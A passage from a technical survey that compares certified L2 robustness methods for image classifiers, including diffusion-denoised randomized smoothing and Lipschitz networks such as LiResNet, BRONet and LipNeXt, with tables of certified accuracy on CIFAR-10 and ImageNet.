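The method set records on ImageNet at radii 0.5 and 1.0. At 2.0 it scored 0.9 points below the 2022 ensemble with diverse gradients, although the paper claims better results than any earlier defence up to that radius. A difference that small means little with 1,000 test images. At 3.0 the method was clearly behind. Carlini and colleagues suspect that with the strong noise used for large radii, the denoiser adds false evidence for the wrong class.

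On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues set a record only at radius 0.5. They also claim the lead at 0.25, because they list Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier at 74.9% instead of 81%. They probably used the lower figure because they compared only results at noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and less noise suits such a small radius.

The CIFAR-10 figures come from a transformer that Carlini and colleagues finetuned on denoised images, so they aren't quite "for free" either. Without finetuning, the transformer's certified accuracy is 76.7% at radius 0.25 and 32.1% at 1.0. Finetuning also raised the certified accuracy of a smaller Wide-ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 alone, from 70.6% to 76.7% at 0.25 and from 26.1% to 36.4% at 1.0. The finetuned Wide-ResNet thus matched the transformer without finetuning at 0.25 and beat it at 1.0, despite using no extra data.

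Certification became slower. The CIFAR-10 denoiser and classifier together process 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 graphics card, so the usual 100,000 copies take about two minutes per image, and the full test set takes two weeks. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image.

### DensePure

Running the diffusion model for many steps lowers accuracy because the result is random. Carlini and colleagues also tested a sampler that takes many steps without adding fresh noise, and it did better than a single step. At sigma 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% and the transformer's from 50.8% to 54.0%. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) kept the randomness, denoising each image several times and taking a vote over the resulting predictions.

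They prove that, with a perfect diffusion model, the random multi-step process started from a noisy input x_a produces a picture x with probability density

$$P(x\mid x_a)\;\propto\;p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here p(x) is the density of natural images, so likely outputs are realistic and close to the input. One-step denoising returns the average of all these possible images, which explains the blur. For each noisy copy, DensePure draws 40 separate images, using ten denoising steps for each, then classifies them and records the majority label as that copy's vote.

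The inner vote makes the outer one more decisive. Suppose 70% of the denoised versions of each noisy copy of the frog get the label "frog". With one version per copy, "frog" wins 70% of the votes, and at sigma 0.5 the radius is about 0.26. With 40 versions per copy, "frog" wins more than 99% of the votes and the radius is about 1.25 (ignoring sampling error). Real noisy copies vary, and the inner majority is wrong on some of them, so the actual gain is smaller.

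Xiao and colleagues used the same diffusion models and main classifiers as Carlini and colleagues, without finetuning, and reran the one-step method for comparison.

| ImageNet, certified accuracy at L2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising, as first published | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| One-step denoising, rerun by Xiao and colleagues | 74.0% | 59.8% | 47.0% | 31.0% | 19.0% |
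| DensePure | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Clean accuracy of DensePure | 84.0% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |

DensePure set records at every radius in the table. Its gain over the published one-step figures is almost 13 points at radius 1.0. The rerun is the better comparison, and DensePure's gain over it is 7 points at radius 1.0 and 11 at 2.0. Every figure Xiao and colleagues report for the two methods in their main comparison is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests they tested on 500 images. With so few images, the choice of test subset could explain part of the gap between the two one-step rows.

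On CIFAR-10, DensePure reached a certified accuracy of 76.6% at radius 0.25 and 37.4% at radius 1.0, both below the 2019 records. Its gains were larger with weaker classifiers. With an ImageNet Wide-ResNet at sigma 0.25, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 48% to 61%.

Using more denoising steps lowered certified accuracy without the inner vote, in line with Carlini and colleagues' finding, but raised it with the vote. The benefit of extra votes levelled off at about 40. Each noisy copy needs 400 runs of the diffusion model instead of one, so a single photograph with 10,000 copies would need four million runs.

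### A partial check on DensePure

In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) reran both methods on 250 ImageNet images while testing their own. Their method starts from pure noise instead of a noisy photograph. At each of 20 steps, the diffusion model predicts a picture, the method shifts that prediction towards the real photograph, and fresh noise hides part of the shift.

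Each shift reveals some information about the photograph, and a certificate has to account for all of it. Shpilevskiy and colleagues add up this information using rules from differential privacy and stop using the photograph once the total equals what a single noisy copy at the chosen sigma would reveal. The usual radius formula then applies, even though the amount of noise at each step depends on earlier steps.

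The results below are for radius zero, where certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right without abstaining.

| Noise level | One-step denoising | DensePure, 1 vote | DensePure, 5 votes | Adaptive method, 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.0% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 60.4% |
| 1.5 | 38.4% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| 2.0 | 26.8% | 25.6% | 31.2% | 32.0% |

In a rerun with five votes, DensePure showed no gain over one-step denoising at sigma 1.0. Xiao and colleagues had reported certified accuracy of 67.8% for DensePure and 64.6% for one-step denoising at the same noise level and radius. The rerun doesn't contradict their result, because they used 40 votes and the standard error with 250 images is about three points. With more noise, DensePure had a clear advantage even with five votes.

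The rerun provides little evidence about the two DensePure records. The 67.0% at radius 1.0 used sigma 0.5, which Shpilevskiy and colleagues did not test. The 42.2% at radius 2.0 used sigma 1.0, but most of DensePure's reported advantage at that noise level appears at larger radii, and five votes may be too few to produce it. Independent results support the claim that voting helps but have not confirmed the size of the gain.

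The adaptive method did not set a record. Its best version certified 61.2% at radius zero, below even DensePure's 67.0% at radius 1.0. It improved on one-step denoising only at sigma 1.5 and 2.0, and with one vote per copy, that advantage shrank as the radius grew.

Increasing the number of votes from one to five raised certified accuracy but slightly lowered the share of images on which the most frequent label was correct. Voting strengthens a correct majority on easy images, but it can strengthen a wrong one on hard images, where several labels compete.

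### Training on the denoiser's mistakes

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) returned to a single denoising step and focused on the classifier. The denoised image equals the clean image plus sigma times the error in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. The classifier therefore receives images that differ from those it was trained on. This difference, called covariate shift, grows with sigma.

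Carlini and colleagues' finetuning exposes the classifier to typical errors of this kind, whereas Hedayatnia and colleagues search for more harmful ones. They add random noise to a training image, denoise it, and compute the classifier's loss. They then change the noise slightly in the direction that raises the loss, denoise again, and train the classifier on the result. This resembles the adversarial training of 2019, except that the attack changes the noise instead of the picture. Certification is unchanged and uses 10,000 noisy copies per image.

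For CIFAR-10, they used ResNet-110, the same architecture as Cohen and colleagues. The last row of the table shows a result that their comparison omits.

| CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at L2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2019, with extra data | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-110 finetuned on typical errors | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
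| ResNet-110 finetuned on bad errors | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |
| Transformer finetuned on typical errors, 2022 | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

In the September 2025 comparison, Salman and colleagues' 2019 classifier still leads at the small radii. Its lead at 0.5 is only 0.6 points, or three of the 500 test images, and the transformer scores higher than both the classifier and the runner-up. At 0.25, the transformer's 79.3% beats the 74.9% that the comparison lists for the 2019 classifier, but that figure understates the classifier's score. Salman and colleagues reported 81% in their own paper, so the 2019 classifier keeps its lead over these denoising methods at 0.25.

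At radius 1.0, the new method raised the record from 40% to 46.6%, with a clean accuracy of 75.2%. Not all of the gain comes from the search for bad errors, since finetuning on typical errors already gave 42.8%. Carlini and colleagues got only 36.4% from the same recipe with a Wide-ResNet, and the reason for the difference is unclear. At radius 2.0, the new method certified 27.2%, compared with 20.3% for the 2022 ensemble. Both leads are about three times the standard error of a 500-image test. The two results need different noise levels, 0.5 and 1.0. Dual Randomized Smoothing avoids having to choose between levels by setting the noise for each image.

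On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best results at all radii, but they compare their method only with one-step denoising. Their certified accuracy is 64% at radius 1.0 and 40% at 2.0, compared with DensePure's 67.0% and 42.2%. They tested 100 images, so the standard error is about five points and these differences could be due to chance. If tests on more images give similar figures, the method comes close to DensePure with one denoising step instead of 400 and a classifier of 87 million parameters instead of 305 million.

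### Attempts to make certification cheaper

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) runs the network once on the clean picture instead of on noisy copies, and calculates how its internal features respond to small pixel changes. Assuming that this response stays linear, the method estimates how noise would spread the class scores. It converts that estimate into a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of class probabilities), draws 100,000 samples, and counts how often "frog" has the highest probability. The count goes into the usual confidence bound and radius formula.

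This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, the time for one small network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

Lin and colleagues also report 75.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0. This would be a record, but it isn't comparable with the other figures because the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the error from assuming that the network is linear. That assumption is reasonable for small changes, but noise at sigma 0.5 is not small.

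In their own tests on a network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing with real noisy copies certified 8.4% of images at radius zero and none at radius 1.0. Their fast method, also used with a classifier trained without noise, certifies 85.4% and 75.2% at those radii. Its predictions should also mostly match those of the undefended network. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks at radius 0.5 often reduce the accuracy of modern classifiers to nearly zero, so a certified accuracy of 81.1% at that radius is hard to believe. The method makes certification faster, but it estimates the radius rather than proving it.

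The same paper lists UCAN, a 2025 method based on asymmetric noise, at 74.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0. Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others naturally certifies an ellipsoid rather than a ball. Whether the 74.0% is comparable with the other results depends on how UCAN converts the ellipsoid into a single radius.

Better statistics can also speed up certification, though less drastically. A 2024 method by Voracek still samples real noisy copies but uses confidence bounds that stay valid as votes come in, so sampling can stop early. In Lin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with a network trained on noise, it certified 22.0% at radius 1.0 in 1.2 seconds per image, compared with 21.8% in 9.8 seconds for the standard procedure.

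## Lipschitz networks under L2

A Lipschitz network gives a deterministic certificate after a single run, without the sampling that smoothing needs. Every layer must limit how much its output changes when its input changes. For years, this constraint kept these networks small and inaccurate. At the start of 2019, the best deterministic single-network result on CIFAR-10 at L2 radius 36/255 was 51.96%. Lipschitz networks raised it to about 59% in 2021 and to 81.7% in January 2026. On ImageNet, they now certify 41.2% of images at the same radius, but only 22.4% at radius 1.0.

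### From the margin to a radius

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. For a classifier with the score vector f, under the L2 norm, this means

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2\le L\,\|x'-x\|_2$$

Suppose "frog" has the highest score and "cat" the second highest, with a margin of m between them. A perturbation of length r can move the score vector by at most Lr. To close the gap, an attacker wants "frog" to fall and "cat" to rise. The most effective way to use a movement of length Lr is to split it equally between the two scores, so that each changes by Lr/√2. The margin then shrinks by √2·Lr, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality no other movement of that length shrinks it more. "Frog" therefore stays ahead of "cat", and of every class with a lower score, at any distance below

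$$R=\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

If L is 1 and the margin is 0.3, the certified radius is 0.3/√2, or about 0.212. The image is therefore certified at 36/255 (0.141) but not at 72/255 (0.282), which would take a margin of about 0.4. Because the radius is a lower bound, an adversarial example may or may not exist within 72/255.

The √2 comes from bounding the whole score vector at once. With only a separate 1-Lipschitz bound on each score, both scores could change by the full r, and the radius would fall to 0.15.

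A large margin does not guarantee robustness by itself, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L by ten. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 gave the image a margin of 10.2, which dropped to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

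### Bounding a network layer by layer

The certificate requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, L. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer stretches any vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give a short proof in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on L. For example, if one layer at most doubles distances and the next at most triples them, the two together increase distances at most sixfold.

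The product is a valid bound but often a very loose one, because it is calculated as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they change nothing. Their true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1 but the product is about a million, so a certificate based on the product would be about a million times too small.

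Stacking orthogonal layers does not loosen the Lipschitz bound. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. A stack of such layers also preserves length, however they are aligned, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1, the same as the product of the layers' norms.

The activation functions have to preserve length too. ReLU turns the pair (−3, 2) into (0, 2), which is a little over half as long. Lipschitz networks usually replace it with MaxMin, which sorts each pair of values and so turns (−3, 2) into (2, −3) without changing its length.

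Orthogonal layers also help training because they preserve the gradient's length as it passes back through the network. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) explain in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* that a 1-Lipschitz layer can shrink the gradient but never enlarge it. If each layer kept 90% of the gradient's length, only 1.5% would be left after 40 layers.

### GloRo: training against the bound

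Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (*Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, 2021) kept ordinary layers and trained the network to have a small Lipschitz bound. Their GloRo networks add a class meaning "not robust", which is the eleventh class on CIFAR-10. Its score is the runner-up's score plus the most the runner-up could gain on the top class within the chosen radius.

In the example above, suppose "frog" scores 1.0 and "cat" scores 0.7. At radius 36/255, the possible gain is 0.2, so the eleventh class scores 0.9. "Frog" still scores highest, so the prediction is certified. At radius 72/255, the possible gain is 0.4, so the eleventh class scores 1.1 and the network outputs "not robust".

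Training treats the eleventh class like any other, except that it is never the correct label. Widening the margin or lowering the network's Lipschitz bound makes the network less likely to predict this class, so the loss discourages any steepness that classification doesn't need. Leino and colleagues compute the bound as the product of the layers' spectral norms, which they estimate with the power method, repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer. Stopping this too early gives too low a bound and can make certificates false. The bound is fixed after training, so a certificate takes hardly more time than a prediction.

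Leino and colleagues proved that if some classifier's local bounds certify a finite set of images, then another classifier exists whose global constant certifies the same images with the same labels. Earlier work had suggested that a single bound for all inputs would be too crude, and that each image needed its own local bound. Certified images with different labels must be more than two radii apart, so one can place the boundary halfway between them and let the score rise steadily with distance from it, which makes the function equally steep everywhere. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier, or that the computed bound will be close to the classifier's true constant.

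On CIFAR-10, GloRo reached 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy at 36/255, according to a later comparison in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024). The 2018 convex-relaxation network scored 16 points lower on clean accuracy and 6 points lower on certified accuracy.

### Orthogonal convolutions

Most layers in an image network are convolutions, which compute each output pixel from a small neighbourhood of input pixels and use the same filter at every position. A convolution can be written as a matrix that acts on the whole image, but this matrix is enormous, and making the small filter orthogonal does not make the whole matrix orthogonal. BCOP, a 2019 method, could build only some orthogonal convolutions.

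Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, solved the problem with a Fourier transform. In the frequency domain, a convolution splits into independent matrix multiplications, one for each frequency. A 32-by-32 feature map has 1,024 frequencies, and each matrix has only as many rows as there are channels. If all these small matrices preserve length, so does the convolution. They make each one orthogonal with the Cayley transform:

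$$Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1},\qquad A=W-W^{\top}$$

Subtracting the transpose makes A skew-symmetric (A = −Aᵀ), so the inverse always exists and Q is always orthogonal. Training can therefore change the weights W freely. In the frequency domain the matrices are complex, and the conjugate transpose replaces the transpose. The layer has to invert a matrix at every frequency, which requires a lot of computation when there are many channels, and its filters wrap around the edges of the image.

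The first CIFAR-10 result with Cayley layers was 59.16% certified accuracy, less than a percentage point above GloRo. Later comparisons list a network called Cayley Large at 61.4% certified accuracy and 74.6% clean accuracy.

Skew orthogonal convolutions, also from 2021, use the same A but map it through the exponential series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is orthogonal for any skew-symmetric A. Each successive power of A applies the same convolution once more, so the layer needs neither a Fourier transform nor an inverse. Implementations cut the series off after a few terms, which leaves a small error. Singla and colleagues bounded it at 2.42 millionths per layer, so even with 40 layers L is at most 1.0001. The repeated convolutions slow down prediction, because one can't precompute and store the finished filter.

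Singla and colleagues then changed the activation function and the loss. The MaxMin activation reflects a pair of values across the diagonal whenever the second is larger. Their Householder activation reflects across a line whose angle the network learns, and it still preserves length. They also added certificate regularization, which rewards a larger margin on images the network already classifies correctly, because the usual loss hardly changes once the right class is clearly ahead. With 15 layers, the new activation raised certified accuracy from 61.36% to 61.92%, and the new loss raised it to 62.96%. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 76.39%.

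The results also showed that these networks got worse beyond 15 or 20 layers, although ordinary image classifiers usually benefit from more. At 40 layers, the network certified only 59.04% with both changes and 54.39% without them.

LOT (2022) replaces a weight matrix V with the closest orthogonal matrix, (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)V, and computes the inverse square root with Newton's method. A table in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) lists LOT with 64.3% certified accuracy and 77.1% clean accuracy.

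SLL (2023) builds the activation σ into the layer, which keeps its input and subtracts a correction:

$$h(x)=x-2WD^{-1}\sigma(W^{\top}x+b)$$

D is a diagonal matrix computed from the absolute values in WᵀW. It scales the correction down just enough that the layer cannot increase the distance between any two inputs. W need not be orthogonal, although Hu and colleagues note that training makes such layers nearly orthogonal in practice. D is easy to invert because it is diagonal, and SLL's largest CIFAR-10 network had 236 million parameters, compared with 18 million for LOT. That network's certified accuracy is 65.8% in the 2024 comparison and 64.8% in the 2026 one, and its clean accuracy is 73.3% in both. Its certified accuracy is at most 1.5 points higher than LOT's, and its clean accuracy is almost 4 points lower.

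### LiResNet and the EMMA loss

From 2021 to early 2023, new layer constructions raised the record by only about 6 points. The next large gain came from changing the architecture around the layers. Deep networks for ordinary image classification use residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where g contains convolutions and activations. A simple upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of such a block is 1 plus the constant of g, and it is exact only if g(x) changes in the same direction as x. If each g has a constant of 1, the bound for twelve blocks is 2¹², or 4,096.

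In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem with a linear residual block, which computes x + conv(x) and leaves the activation outside. The sum is a single linear map, so one can compute its spectral norm directly instead of adding two bounds. If the convolution multiplied everything by −0.5, for example, the block would halve distances, but adding the bounds would give 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. They called the network LiResNet and trained it with GloRo's kind of bound.

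The LiResNet paper also introduced a loss called EMMA. GloRo's extra class depends only on the strongest competing class, which can change from one training step to the next. EMMA penalizes the worst-case changes toward several wrong classes at once, which makes training more stable. LiResNet reached 70.0% certified accuracy and 82.1% clean accuracy when trained with additional images from a diffusion model.

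### More capacity and more data

In a 2024 paper, Hu and colleagues argued that Lipschitz networks were still too small. LiResNet gained little from more than a dozen blocks and could not fit its CIFAR-10 training images. They suspected that the small looseness in each layer's bound compounds with depth and overly constrains very deep networks. They therefore added capacity at the end of the network, in dense layers, where every output depends on every input.

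| Change, each added to the ones above | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|
| LiResNet as published | 70.0% |
| Eight dense layers before the final layer | 73.4% |
| Orthogonal weights in the layers after the convolutions | 74.5% |
| Orthogonal residual layers in place of the eight dense ones | 75.6% |
| Better generated images, and more of them | 78.1% |

The final model, which later papers call LiResNet++, uses a Cholesky decomposition to make its dense weights orthogonal. This gives the same result as the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which makes the rows of a matrix perpendicular one after another. The convolutions keep GloRo's regularization, because orthogonalizing them would have required Fourier transforms throughout the network. The model has a clean accuracy of 87.0%. Without generated images, its certified accuracy is 69.2%.

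When Hu and colleagues tried other constructions in the dense layers and kept everything else fixed, certified accuracy varied only from 75.4% to 78.1%. The matrix exponential also reached 78.1% but took 51 seconds per training epoch instead of 32.

They also attacked the finished model with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. At 36/255, it still classified 82.3% of test images correctly, so the share of images that are stable lies between 78.1% and 82.3%. At 108/255 the range is wider, from 53.5% to 69.6%, so the certificate may miss many stable images.

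BRONet (2025), by Lai and colleagues, returned to orthogonal convolutions in the frequency domain. Its layers are reflections:

$$I-2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

BRONet's layer reverses the part of each vector that lies in the space spanned by the columns of a matrix V and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. V has fewer columns than rows, so the matrix to invert is smaller than the layer's weight matrix. Brau and colleagues say that BRONet's loss, logit annealing, stops increasing the margin on images where it is already large enough, which frees capacity for the others. With generated data, BRONet certified 78.3% of test images and had 87.2% clean accuracy. It leads LiResNet++ by 0.2 points, or 20 test images.

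Lai and colleagues also reran older constructions with generated data, and Hu and colleagues reprint the results. LOT certified 76.4%, SLL 76.8%, Cayley 77.7% and skew orthogonal convolutions 78.2%. The 2021 Cayley layer was within a point of the 2025 record once it had a modern architecture and more data. This suggests that most of the 19 points gained since 2021 came from architecture, training and data, and little from better ways to make layers orthogonal.

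### How LipNeXt could grow

LipNeXt (January 2026) has up to two billion parameters. All earlier orthogonal constructions store unconstrained weights and convert them into an orthogonal matrix in every layer at every training step. Hu and colleagues removed both this conversion and the convolutions.

In LipNeXt, the orthogonal matrix X is itself the parameter. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step would leave it. LipNeXt instead multiplies X by a small rotation:

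$$X\leftarrow X\exp(\Delta)$$

Here Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Its exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so X stays orthogonal.

Skew orthogonal convolutions use the same exponential but apply it to the full weights, which takes many terms of the series. LipNeXt applies it only to Δ, the change made in one step. Large networks need small learning rates, around 0.001, so Δ is tiny and a few terms are enough. If the size of Δ is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses I + Δ + Δ²/2, where the first omitted term is at most about 0.00002. It adds one or two terms for larger changes and computes the full exponential only if the size reaches 1. Keeping a matrix orthogonal takes at most five extra matrix multiplications per update.

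The small errors add up over many steps, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the closest orthogonal one once per epoch. At regular intervals, it also moves the weights halfway back along their recent path, which steadies training. Without the first correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%, and without the second, it fell to 72.4%.

A network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, normally by convolution. Hu and colleagues state a theorem for the case where each channel has its own filter and the image wraps around at the edges. According to the theorem, a filter that preserves length must have exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. The theorem is false as stated for filters as large as the image: on a row of three pixels, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length. It holds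 for 3-by-3 filters on any feature map at least five pixels wide. The certificate doesn't depend on the theorem, because a shift only rearranges values and so always preserves length.

LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. Each block works as follows:

1. Add a learned value for each position, so the network can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
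3. Move one sixteenth of the channels one pixel to the left, and the same share to the right, up and down. The other three quarters stay in place.
4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, then apply a second orthogonal matrix and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

A single block passes information only between adjacent pixels, but over many blocks the information can travel across the image. The shifts have no parameters and take almost no computation, but without them the CIFAR-10 network certified 53.6% instead of 73.2%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

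LipNeXt's remaining computation is almost entirely matrix multiplication, which graphics cards do quickly, and the model can train with 16-bit numbers. LiResNet sometimes overflowed at that precision, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, for which current software has no comparable low-precision format. On eight H100 graphics cards, an ImageNet epoch took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with one billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. Brau and colleagues caution that at reduced precision, the validity of the Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as in certification.

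### The CIFAR-10 records at 36/255

| Network | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Parameters | Generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, 2021 | 58.4% | 77.0% | – | no |
| Cayley, 2021, first result | 59.16% | – | – | no |
| Cayley Large | 61.4% | 74.6% | 21 million | no |
| Skew orthogonal convolutions with Householder activations, 2021 | 62.96% | 76.39% | – | no |
| LOT, 2022 | 64.3% | 77.1% | 18 million | no |
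| SLL, 2023 | 64.8% or 65.8% | 73.3% | 236 million | no |
| LiResNet, 2023 | 70.0% | 82.1% | – | yes |
| LiResNet++, 2024 | 78.1% | 87.0% | 83 million | yes |
| BRONet, 2025 | 70.6% | 81.6% | 68 million | no |
| BRONet, 2025 | 78.3% | 87.2% | 68 million | yes |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 73.2% | 85.0% | 256 million | no |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 81.7% | 92.7% | 512 million | yes |

LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.4 points with generated data, but much of that lead comes from size. Without generated data, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters, slightly fewer than BRONet's 68 million, certifies 71.2%, just 0.6 points more than BRONet. With generated data, the 256-million-parameter version certifies 79.2%, and doubling its size adds the remaining 2.5 points of the lead. The new design helps by making networks this large practical.

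Larger networks improved certified accuracy only when there was enough training data. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network without adding generated images, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network learns stable predictions for its training images that don't carry over to new ones.

### ImageNet

LiResNet was the first network to provide fast deterministic certificates on full-size ImageNet. The papers report results at a radius of 36/255, carried over from CIFAR-10, and some also report results at 1.0. At the smaller radius, a perturbation spread evenly over a full-size image changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

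| Network | Parameters | Generated data | 36/255, certified | 36/255, clean | 1.0, certified | 1.0, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 35.0% | 45.6% | 14.2% | 18.8% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 38.3% | 49.0% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 37.6% | 49.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 40.7% | 52.3% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 40.3% | 55.9% | 21.1% | 40.2% |
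| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% | 41.0% |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so the two results in each row come from different networks. Their claimed 3-point lead at 36/255 holds only against networks trained without generated data. BRONet with generated data had already reached 40.7%, half a point less than LipNeXt, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt leads much more clearly in clean accuracy, with 57.0% compared with 52.3%. The paper reports no LipNeXt run on ImageNet with generated images, so it is unknown whether they would help there too.

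LipNeXt's gain over LiResNet is larger at radius 1.0. LiResNet classified only 18.8% of clean images correctly, so it is hardly usable as a classifier. LipNeXt more than doubles this clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy by 8.2 points. But smoothing had already reached 37% certified accuracy at this radius in 2019 and 67.0% in 2022.

To find out how size affects the results, Hu and colleagues trained networks of different widths (numbers of channels) and depths on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at radius 1.0. With 32 layers, the results were:

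| Width | 1,024 | 1,456 | 2,048 | 2,896 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 40.5% | 43.5% | 45.8% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 22.9% | 24.5% | 26.2% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

Each larger network has roughly twice as many parameters as the one before it and gains 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Earlier Lipschitz networks stopped improving at far smaller sizes.

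Depth helped less. With the width fixed at 2,048:

| Layers | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 30.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 22.4% | 24.7% | 26.2% | 26.9% | 26.8% |

The gains shrink after 32 layers and stop after 64. In a third experiment, all networks had one billion parameters and differed only in depth and width. Certified accuracy was highest with 32 layers, at 30.0%, and fell to 28.6% with 8 wider layers and 28.9% with 128 narrower ones.

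That last network, with 128 layers and a width of 2,048, also appears in the depth experiment, where its certified accuracy is 26.8%. The paper doesn't explain the 2.1-point difference. If the higher figure is right, depth was still helping at 128 layers. If the two figures come from separate training runs, chance can produce differences as large as those between many of the networks tested. The width results are more convincing because accuracy rises steadily over five widths.

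On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1.0 and 0.9 at 36/255. At that rate, ten more doublings would add only 13 points at radius 1.0, so size alone is unlikely to close the gap to smoothing.

Lipschitz networks also can't use the transformers that smoothing uses on ImageNet without modifying them. A transformer's attention layers use the image itself to compute how much weight to give each part of it. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the larger its inputs are, the faster its output can change. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues wrote in their October 2026 tutorial that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The tutorial covers no construction newer than LipNeXt,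 whose results appear to be the latest deterministic L2 records on both datasets.

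## How the L2 leader changes with the radius

On CIFAR-10, the best Lipschitz network is about level with smoothing at radius 36/255 and clearly behind it from 0.25 upwards. On ImageNet, smoothing leads by a wide margin at every radius. The table shows the best certified accuracy of each family. "At least" marks a smoothing figure that follows from a result at a larger radius, and a dash means no published figure.

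| Dataset and L2 radius | Best smoothing result | Best Lipschitz result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | at least 81% | 81.7% (LipNeXt) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 81% (adversarial training, 2019) | 69.5% (LiResNet++) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 65.5% (one-step denoising) | 52.2% (LiResNet++) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 46.6% (finetuning on bad errors) | 35.1% (LiResNet++) |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 27.2% (finetuning on bad errors) | – |
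| ImageNet, 36/255 | at least 77.8% | 41.2% (LipNeXt) |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 67.0% (DensePure) | 22.4% (LipNeXt) |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 42.2% (DensePure) | – |

The table leaves out two smoothing results above 70% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0. One method estimates its radii instead of proving them, and the other may measure the radius differently.

### Who really leads at 36/255

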